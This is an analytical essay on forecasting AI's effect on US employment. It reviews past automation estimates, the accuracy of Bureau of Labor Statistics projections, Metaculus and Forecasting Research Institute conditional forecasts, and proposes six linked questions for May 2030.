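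No employment statistic can disprove Frey and Osborne's claim as they worded it, but other writers have treated it as a forecast. Handel (2026), in *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, describes their study as concluding that AI and robots might eliminate nearly half of US jobs between 2010 and 2030. The Bureau's article goes further and treats the 47% as a forecast fall in the total number of jobs. Read that way, the claim is failing badly, since the number of US jobs rose from 150.9 million in 2008 to 162.8 million in 2019.

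Their method explains why the number was so large. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model, based on those judgments and data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each occupation needs, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. If the probability was above 70%, they counted everyone in that occupation as high risk.

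Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated Frey and Osborne's estimate in 2016 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used a survey of what individual workers do, because people in the same occupation often have different tasks. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues estimated a separate risk for each worker and found that only 9% of US jobs were above the same 70% cutoff.

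Suppose there are 100 bookkeepers. The 24 who work alone each have a risk of 85%, and the other 76 each have a risk of 60%.

| | Score by occupation | Score by worker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 98% for everyone | 85% for 24 people, 60% for 76 |
| Average risk | 98% | 66% |
| Counted as high risk | 100 | 24 |

The average risk falls by a third, but the high-risk count falls by three-quarters. The 9% is therefore not a forecast that AI would eliminate 9% of jobs, and could be compatible with much larger losses. Small changes to the cutoff can also change the count. *Being Automated or Not?* (2022) used a 69% cutoff and scored file clerks at 70.02% and real estate brokers at 69.68%, so a 70% cutoff would have excluded every broker.

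### Telemarketers and truck drivers

Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a score of 99%, one of their highest. The Bureau counted 341,600 telemarketers in 2008 and 167,700 in 2018, a fall of 51%, when it had projected a fall of 11%. Its researchers attribute the decline mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID. A bet that the number of telemarketers would fall would have won, but probably not if it had also required AI to be the cause.

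Predictions about truck drivers' jobs usually started from predictions about driverless vehicles. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted that autonomous cars would be widely available within five years (Atalay, 2020, *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*). They were not, and the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from 1.80 million in 2008 to 1.96 million in 2018. This is good evidence against the predicted date, but it shows very little about how driverless trucks would affect jobs, because hardly any were on the road. A conditional question would be more useful, such as whether driver employment will fall by a quarter within five years after driverless trucks first carry a tenth of US freight.

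Some estimates also overstated how many drivers were vulnerable to self-driving trucks. They counted about 3 million, although only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers and other vehicles that rarely make long highway trips.

### Translators and interpreters

Michigan Public (June 2024) reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". The number of US interpreters and translators fell from 78,300 in 2023, according to Slator, to 73,900 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*. That 6% drop is too small to call a massacre, and some of it could be sampling error because the occupation is so small.

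Official forecasters did not do well either. Slator reported at the time that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of interpreter and translator jobs to grow from 68,200 in 2016 to 80,300 in 2026. To reach that, the number would have to grow 9% in a single year. Median pay rose 5% in 2024 but only 0.4% in 2025, less than inflation. These figures leave out the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs.

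The official category also combines interpreters with translators. Demand for sign language interpreters is growing, while AI mostly affects written translation. If half of the 78,300 were translators and they accounted for the whole decline, their number would have fallen by 11%.

The losses look much larger when employment is compared with what it would have been without machine translation. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the US and found weaker translator employment where people used Google Translate more. Convoco gives their result as about 28,000 fewer new translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than expected. If that is right, the occupation was 26% smaller in 2023 than it would otherwise have been, even though it had grown substantially since 2010.

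Evidence from other countries is also mixed. *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (The Next Web, 2024) covers a 2024 survey by a British writers' union, in which 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reports that the number of translators in China is growing by 0.9% a year, although the industry's output fell in 2025. The output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation, so customers may have been buying more translation than it suggests.

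### Wrong dates and early refutations

Alarmists have most often been wrong about dates. Hinton and Brin both said five years. ITIF (2017) quotes a prediction that technology would eliminate 80% to 90% of US jobs within 10 to 15 years, or between 2027 and 2032. The US has more jobs now than it did in 2017. Alarmists also tend to treat exposure as a forecast of job losses. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), an Anthropic report, cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to offshoring. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

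Skeptics tend to treat a delay as a refutation, as they did with tellers. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a technology will eliminate most jobs in an occupation at some point in the next 20 years, with every year equally likely. If nothing has happened after five years, the chance should fall only to 43%:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) = 43%

After 15 years without losses, it should be 20%. Five years without losses refute a prediction of losses "within five years", but they are weak evidence about the technology's eventual effect.

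Skeptics can be vague too. A 2016 article published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that unemployment and labor force participation would be "similar to today's" in 25 years. The prediction has a date, 2041, but the article does not define "similar". Participation has already fallen by about a percentage point since 2016, largely because the population is aging, and it is unclear whether that counts against the prediction.

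### How accurate official projections have been

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has been forecasting employment by occupation for about 80 years. In *How predictable is job destruction?* (October 2025), the economist Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn the Bureau's old written outlooks into numbers he could score. According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), occupations that the Bureau expected to grow strongly grew significantly more than those it expected to grow slowly or shrink. But its forecasts were only slightly better than assuming that each occupation would continue its trend from the previous decade. Part of the difficulty was predicting which technologies would matter. In 1963, for example, the Bureau expected supersonic airliners, which never became common, to slow the growth in airline jobs.

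The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014 to 2024, reports that the Bureau correctly predicted growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups. That is only slightly better than the 82% it would have scored by predicting growth for every group, since 18 of the 22 major groups grew. The Bureau also expected average growth of 6.5%, but the actual figure was 12.9%.

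For detailed occupations, the Bureau compared its projections with a simple model in which every occupation keeps the same share of total employment. The Bureau's projections were closer for 475 of 820 occupations, and their total error was 7% smaller. Massenkoff's benchmark is harder to beat because it assumes past trends continue.

Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the Bureau often gets the direction right but underestimates the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. The Bureau's article on at-risk occupations has examples:

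| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected, 2008–2018 | Actual, 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| News analysts and reporters | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Loan officers | +49% | +10% | −4% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |

Past trends were a better guide than the projections for the first four occupations, which were already shrinking quickly, but a much worse guide for the last two, which had been growing fast.

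The article gives both a projection and an outcome for 26 at-risk occupations. As a group they grew by 7.5%, almost exactly the 7.8% the Bureau had projected, but only because the errors canceled out. The median error for a single occupation was about 13 percentage points. Ten of the 26 (38%) ended up at least 10 points below their projections, in a decade before generative AI. A ten-year question with that threshold would therefore often resolve Yes even if AI had no effect. These occupations are not a random sample, though, and changes in definitions probably explain some of the misses.

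Official projections are also weak evidence against mass unemployment, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the target year. Handel nonetheless uses them to argue against mass job loss. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau projects 5.9 million more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, a rise of 3%, while the median forecast on Metaculus is a fall of 4%. Part of that disagreement comes from the Bureau's assumption, so someone using its projection to bet against the Metaculus forecasters would first need to judge how likely full employment is.

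## Using a set of linked questions instead of one

The number of US jobs in 2035 will show whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics or the Metaculus forecasters were closer, but it won't show why. Employment could fall because AI replaced office workers, because of a recession, or because more people retired.

Several questions together can narrow down the cause of job losses. Suppose office employment falls, and the cause is either AI displacement or a severe recession. If such a fall has an 80% chance under displacement and a 50% chance in a recession, it multiplies the odds in favor of displacement by only 1.6. Suppose employment in hands-on jobs, such as construction and cleaning, also holds steady, which has an 80% chance under displacement and a 10% chance in a recession. That multiplies the odds by 8. Together the two answers multiply the odds by 12.8, assuming that, for a given cause,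 one answer doesn't affect the chance of the other.

The questions should also cover different stages of the process. *Position* (Lee, 2026) treats four stages as separate things to predict: what AI can do, whether firms adopt it, how they reorganize work, and what happens to total employment.

### The Metaculus hub

Metaculus opened its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in 2026. On December 5, 2026, its dashboard listed 93 forecasts about employment, pay, hours, education and AI use, for dates up to 2035. Each came from 25 to 63 people. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain their reasoning.

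The hub covers 15 occupational groups, from software developers to janitors. Metaculus looked for large groups, a mix of high and low exposure to AI, and jobs that the media often describe as threatened. It uses OEWS estimates to settle the questions. This works for 2030 and 2035, because those estimates will share no survey panels with the 2025 estimate. But the May 2027 estimate will share two of its six panels with the May 2025 estimate, so the 2027 questions will partly compare a sample with itself.

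If the government revises its list of occupations, Metaculus will use crosswalks to convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories, so forecasters know which categories count. But if an occupation splits in two, someone still has to choose the percentages used in the conversion.

Metaculus also compares the three most vulnerable occupations with the three least vulnerable. In the December forecasts for 2035, the largest declines are for software developers (−10.4%), financial specialists (−9.7%) and services sales representatives (−8.8%). The largest increases are for registered nurses (+11.8%), engineers (+4.9%) and physicians (+4.0%). The two groups' averages differ by 16.5 percentage points, but Metaculus picks the occupations by their forecasts, so random guesses would also produce a gap.

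Comparing the forecasts with exposure scores is more informative. Teachers have high exposure scores, but forecasters expect only a 3.3% decline because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect a 6.5% decline for laborers and movers, despite their low scores, because they think robots will take over some warehouse work.

Forecasts on different subjects can also be combined. The median forecasts for 2035 are 2.2% lower employment, a workweek about two hours shorter and 27.5% higher output per hour. Multiplying these together gives about 18% more output than in 2025, or 1.7% growth a year. The Forecasting Research Institute says this matches the typical long-run official or private forecast. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the result is far below AI-driven growth of 10% a year.

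### What happens to the forecast if AI stops improving

The hub's main employment question does not mention AI, so Metaculus added conditional questions to find out how much of the expected decline is due to AI. In one, the condition is that real GDP is growing. In another, it is that AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) stagnate.

| US employment in 2035, compared with 2025 | Median, June 5, 2026 | Median, December 5, 2026 | Middle half of the combined forecast, December | Forecasters, June and December |
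|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | −2.0% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 37, 61 |
| If real GDP is growing | −1.3% | −1.2% | −10.0% to +5.2% | 27, 41 |
| If AI benchmarks stagnate | −0.2% | +0.7% | −5.2% to +6.0% | 29, 48 |

The hub's main page also shows a 4% fall for 2035, but that appears to be one forecaster's estimate. The same person expected a rise of 1% by 2027 and a fall of 0.5% by 2030, while the combined medians for those years are 0% and −0.9%.

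The forecast is 2.9 points higher if AI stagnates, a difference of about 4.8 million people at current employment levels. The bottom of the range rises by about 6 points and the top by only 1.5. So forecasters seem to think further AI progress mainly adds a risk of large job losses.

The true difference they expect between stagnation and progress is probably larger than 2.9 points, because the forecast without a condition already allows for some chance of stagnation. For averages, with p as the probability that the condition is met:

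Forecast without a condition = p × forecast if it is met + (1 − p) × forecast if it is not

If the chance of stagnation is 20%, an overall forecast of −2.2% implies that employment would fall by 3.0% without stagnation, which is 3.7 points below the stagnation forecast. If the chance is 50%, the difference would be 5.9 points. The formula is only approximate here because Metaculus reports medians.

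The same formula suggests a problem with the growth forecast. US output has fallen in about one year in eight since 1948. If the economy has the same chance of shrinking in 2035, employment in that case would have to be nearly 10% below its 2025 level to explain the two medians. The US lost about 6% of its jobs around the 2007–2009 recession. Some forecasters may expect a recession combined with AI losses to reduce employment that much, but part of the difference between the medians probably comes from differences in who answered each question.

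For example, suppose three forecasters predict +2%, 0% and −2%, each giving the same answer to both questions. Two pessimists answer only the unconditional question, with −6% and −8%. The median is 0% with the condition and −2% without it, although nobody thinks the condition makes any difference. In the real data, 61 people answered the main question and 48 answered the one about stagnation. The gap between the medians grew from 1.9 to 2.9 points between June and December as more people joined, and the published medians don't show how much of that growth came from forecasters changing their minds. Metaculus plans to publish a comparison that uses the same forecasters for every question.

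Using the same people would still not isolate AI's effect, because the condition is also evidence about other things that affect jobs. AI might stagnate because of a financial crash or a war that cuts off the supply of chips, and either would also affect jobs directly. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* lists economic crashes and a fall in the value of technology assets among the factors for the stagnation case. It also lists existing models continuing to get cheaper, which means AI could still replace workers after its test scores stopped rising. The problem is more obvious in Metaculus' *US employment change vs 2025 given stagnant AI funding*, which lists a comparison with the dot-com bubble as a factor.

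The growth condition has the opposite problem. It rules out recessions, but AI may be one of the reasons for growth. The factors listed on Metaculus include an expected acceleration in GDP, so assuming growth may also mean assuming more successful AI.

Only one forecast in a conditional pair can be checked. Metaculus' *US job gain from Dec 2025 to Feb 2026 less than 100k* paired two forecasts of where the S&P 500 stock index would close on March 13, 2026. The forecast was 6,968 if the job gain was below 100,000 and 7,001 if it was not. The gain was below 100,000, so Metaculus annulled the 7,001 forecast. The index closed at 6,632, but nobody can check whether it would have closed 33 points higher with a larger job gain. Similarly, if AI keeps improving, nobody will be able to score a forecast of what would have happened if it had stagnated.

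Metaculus also compares its forecasts with the Bureau's projection of 3% growth, which it treats as a baseline with little or no AI. The −2.2% forecast is 5.2 percentage points below that projection, but 2.3 points of the gap remain even if AI stagnates, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to future AI progress. The remaining gap could reflect the spread of today's AI, low immigration, an aging population or the Bureau's assumption of full employment.

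### Asking the same people about every scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, avoids the problem of different forecasters by having each person forecast the same statistics, first without a condition and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public. When someone's answers contradicted each other, the researchers asked them to reconsider.

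The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it:

- Under slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Economists gave this a 39% chance on average.
- Under moderate progress (47%), it can handle almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- Under rapid progress (14%), AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

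| Economists' median forecast | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment at ages 20–24, 2030 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% |

The labor force participation rate fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 61.8% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but new population estimates account for half of that fall. Anyone scoring these forecasts in 2030 will need to remove that effect, or economists who predicted a decline will get credit for the part caused by the new estimates.

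Combining participation and unemployment gives a better estimate of the jobs at stake. With rapid progress, 59.1% of adults are in the labor force in 2030 and 94% of those have jobs, so 55.6% of adults are employed. With slow progress, 58.4% are employed. In a population of 270 million, the difference is about 7.8 million people, whereas participation alone would give about 6.5 million.

The researchers estimate that AI accounts for about half of the long-run decline in the participation rate, which was 62% in February 2026. By 2050, the rate falls by 7 points to 55% in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 points in the slow one. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is 60% of the decline in the rapid scenario, or about 11 million people, which they round down to "roughly half" and 10 million. They caution that this is not a clean causal estimate, because a world with rapid AI progress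 would probably differ in other ways too. The slow scenario also includes some AI progress.

As with Metaculus, a comparison with official projections would exaggerate AI's role. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Congressional Budget Office expects labor force participation of about 62.2% in 2050. The economists' forecast is 3.9 points lower, but even their forecast assuming slow AI progress is 3 points lower.

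Most of the economists invited to the survey did not take part, and those who did were younger and more often European than those on the full list. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for these differences, but weighting can't correct for any greater interest in AI among the participants. Only two of the 69 participants came from the group of well-known economists.

The most useful result for question writers is about what the economists disagree on. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and his colleagues tested this by dividing the spread in the economists' participation forecasts into four parts.

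| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about participation in a given scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about participation in a given scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Economists disagree far more about AI's economic effects than about AI progress. The calculation exaggerates this difference somewhat because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which of those is more likely appear to disagree about economics. Respondents could also imagine different kinds of AI within the same scenario, for example with better or worse robots. But the 2030 forecasts that assume slow progress are only half a point from those that assume no particular scenario, so dividing the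 scenarios more finely would probably not reverse the result.

A question about how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore settle little of what these economists disagree about. A useful set also needs questions about how much people use AI and which jobs grow or shrink.

### Six questions for May 2030

One reading of Amodei's claim about entry-level office jobs is that by May 2030, AI will have reduced the number of office jobs, beginners will have suffered most, and the economy will have kept growing. The following set of questions tests this reading.

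1. By what percentage will employment in US management, professional, sales and office occupations change from 2026 to the 12 months ending in May 2030, according to the household survey (CPS)?
2. By what percentage will employment in all other US occupations change between the same periods, according to the same survey?
3. In the Stanford team's ADP data for May 2030, by what percentage will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI be below the level it would have reached if it had changed at the same rate as in the other three fifths since November 2022?
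4. By what percentage will average monthly hires change from 2026 to the 12 months ending in May 2030, according to JOLTS?
5. What will be the average yearly growth rate of US real GDP from the fourth quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2030, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis?
6. What percentage of US employees will use AI at work every day, according to the latest Gallup survey published by June 30, 2030?

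These rules, a shortened version of the usual fine print, apply to the whole set:

- Use the first release that covers the end of the period. Take the starting figure from the data available on the same day.
- If a population update changes total employment in the household survey by some percentage, change the 2026 counts in questions 1 and 2 by the same percentage.
- If the government revises its list of occupations, use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' crosswalk to convert the 2026 counts.
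- If a month is missing, leave out the same calendar month in both periods. If more than three are missing, the question is void.
- If the Stanford team revises its figure for June 2026, move both thresholds in question 3 by the same number of points. If it has published no figure for May 2030 by the end of that year, question 3 is void.
- If Gallup has published no figure since January 2029, use the Census Bureau's latest share of businesses that use AI for any function. At least 50% counts as high and anything less as low.
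- Round to one decimal place. A result exactly on a threshold counts as reaching it.
- A named arbiter with no stake in the result decides anything else within 30 days. If one question is void, the others still stand.

| Question | Baseline | Low result | High result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office jobs | About 102 million, 2026 | Fall of at least 3% | Rise of at least 5% |
| 2. Hands-on and service jobs | About 62 million, 2026 | Fall of at least 3% | Rise of at least 5% |
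| 3. Young workers' gap | 19%, June 2026 | 10% or less | 30% or more |
| 4. Monthly hires | 5.4 million, October 2026 | Fall of at least 10% | Rise of at least 10% |
| 5. Output growth | 2.4% a year, 2021–2025 | Below 1% | 3% or more |
| 6. Daily AI use | 13%, February 2026 | Below 35% | 35% or more |

For the first five questions, any result between the two thresholds counts as normal. The baselines for the first two questions and the hires question are provisional because the 2026 averages will not be available until early 2027.

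A 3% fall in office jobs would be a loss of about 3 million jobs. That is enough to distinguish the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues (−3.9%) from their mildest one (−0.5%), but far too small to confirm Amodei's claim, which could mean a 12.5% fall if nothing replaced the lost jobs. The answers should therefore give the exact percentage as well as "low" or "high".

The office category includes nurses and teachers, so hospital hiring could hide losses among analysts. OEWS could separate these occupations, but its May 2030 estimate would not come out until 2031 and would include data from 2027. Someone willing to wait could add it as a check.

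The hiring threshold is the least reliable in the set. US hires fell by more than 10% between 2022 and 2024 without a recession, so a low hiring figure is weak evidence by itself. The set still includes hiring because it falls before employment does.

Output growth of 3% lies between the 2.5% the economists forecast with no condition and the 3.3% they forecast if AI progress is rapid. Average growth could hide a short recession early in the period, but its effects might still show up in hands-on employment.

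The 35% threshold for AI use is well below the 52% that Metaculus forecasters expect in 2030, so a result under 35% would be a clear sign of slow adoption. A high result would be less informative, because daily use can be brief. The economists in Karger's study expected AI to assist with about 10% of working hours in 2030. Both forecasts could be right if half of workers use AI every day for a fifth of their working time.

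### Reading the answers together

The table shows the results that each explanation would lead someone to expect.

| Question | AI displacement | Recession | Slow adoption | AI raises demand for labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Office jobs | Low | Normal or low | Normal | High |
| 2. Hands-on and service jobs | Normal or high | Low | Normal | Normal or high |
| 3. Young workers' gap | High | Normal or high | Normal | Normal or low |
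| 4. Monthly hires | Low | Low | Normal | Normal or high |
| 5. Output growth | Normal or high | Low | Normal | High |
| 6. Daily AI use | High | Either | Low | High |

The questions about hands-on jobs and output are the most useful for telling displacement from a recession. The question about the young workers' gap is less useful than it seems, because Meng and Chen found that similar gaps opened around earlier recessions. The question about AI use helps distinguish slow adoption from widespread AI that creates as much work as it removes, since employment alone could look the same in both cases.

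Some causes would still be hard to tell apart. If companies moved office work abroad, office jobs and hiring would be low while hands-on jobs and output were normal, just as if AI had displaced the workers. Low AI use would point to offshoring, but if AI use was high, either cause or both could be responsible. A seventh question about US imports of business services would help.

Employers might also wait for a recession before replacing people with AI. Office jobs, hands-on jobs and output would then all be low while AI use was high. The same pattern could appear if laid-off office workers cut their spending. Repeating the first two questions in 2032 could help distinguish these explanations. After an ordinary recession, hands-on jobs should recover, but office jobs that AI had replaced should not. If weak spending by displaced workers was the cause, both kinds of jobs might stay low.

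Two people who disagree about AI should agree on a table like this one beforehand. Otherwise, each will be able to pick a number from the six that supports their view.

Forecasters should give probabilities for whole patterns of results as well as for single answers, because the single probabilities don't determine the chance of a combination. If someone gives a 25% chance to a low result for office jobs and a 60% chance to high AI use, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 25%. The six questions have 486 possible combinations of results, too many to forecast one by one. Forecasters can more easily give a probability to each of the four patterns in the table and to "none of these", which may well be the most likely result. For a bet, the two sides can attach a payment to each pattern and return the stakes if none fits.
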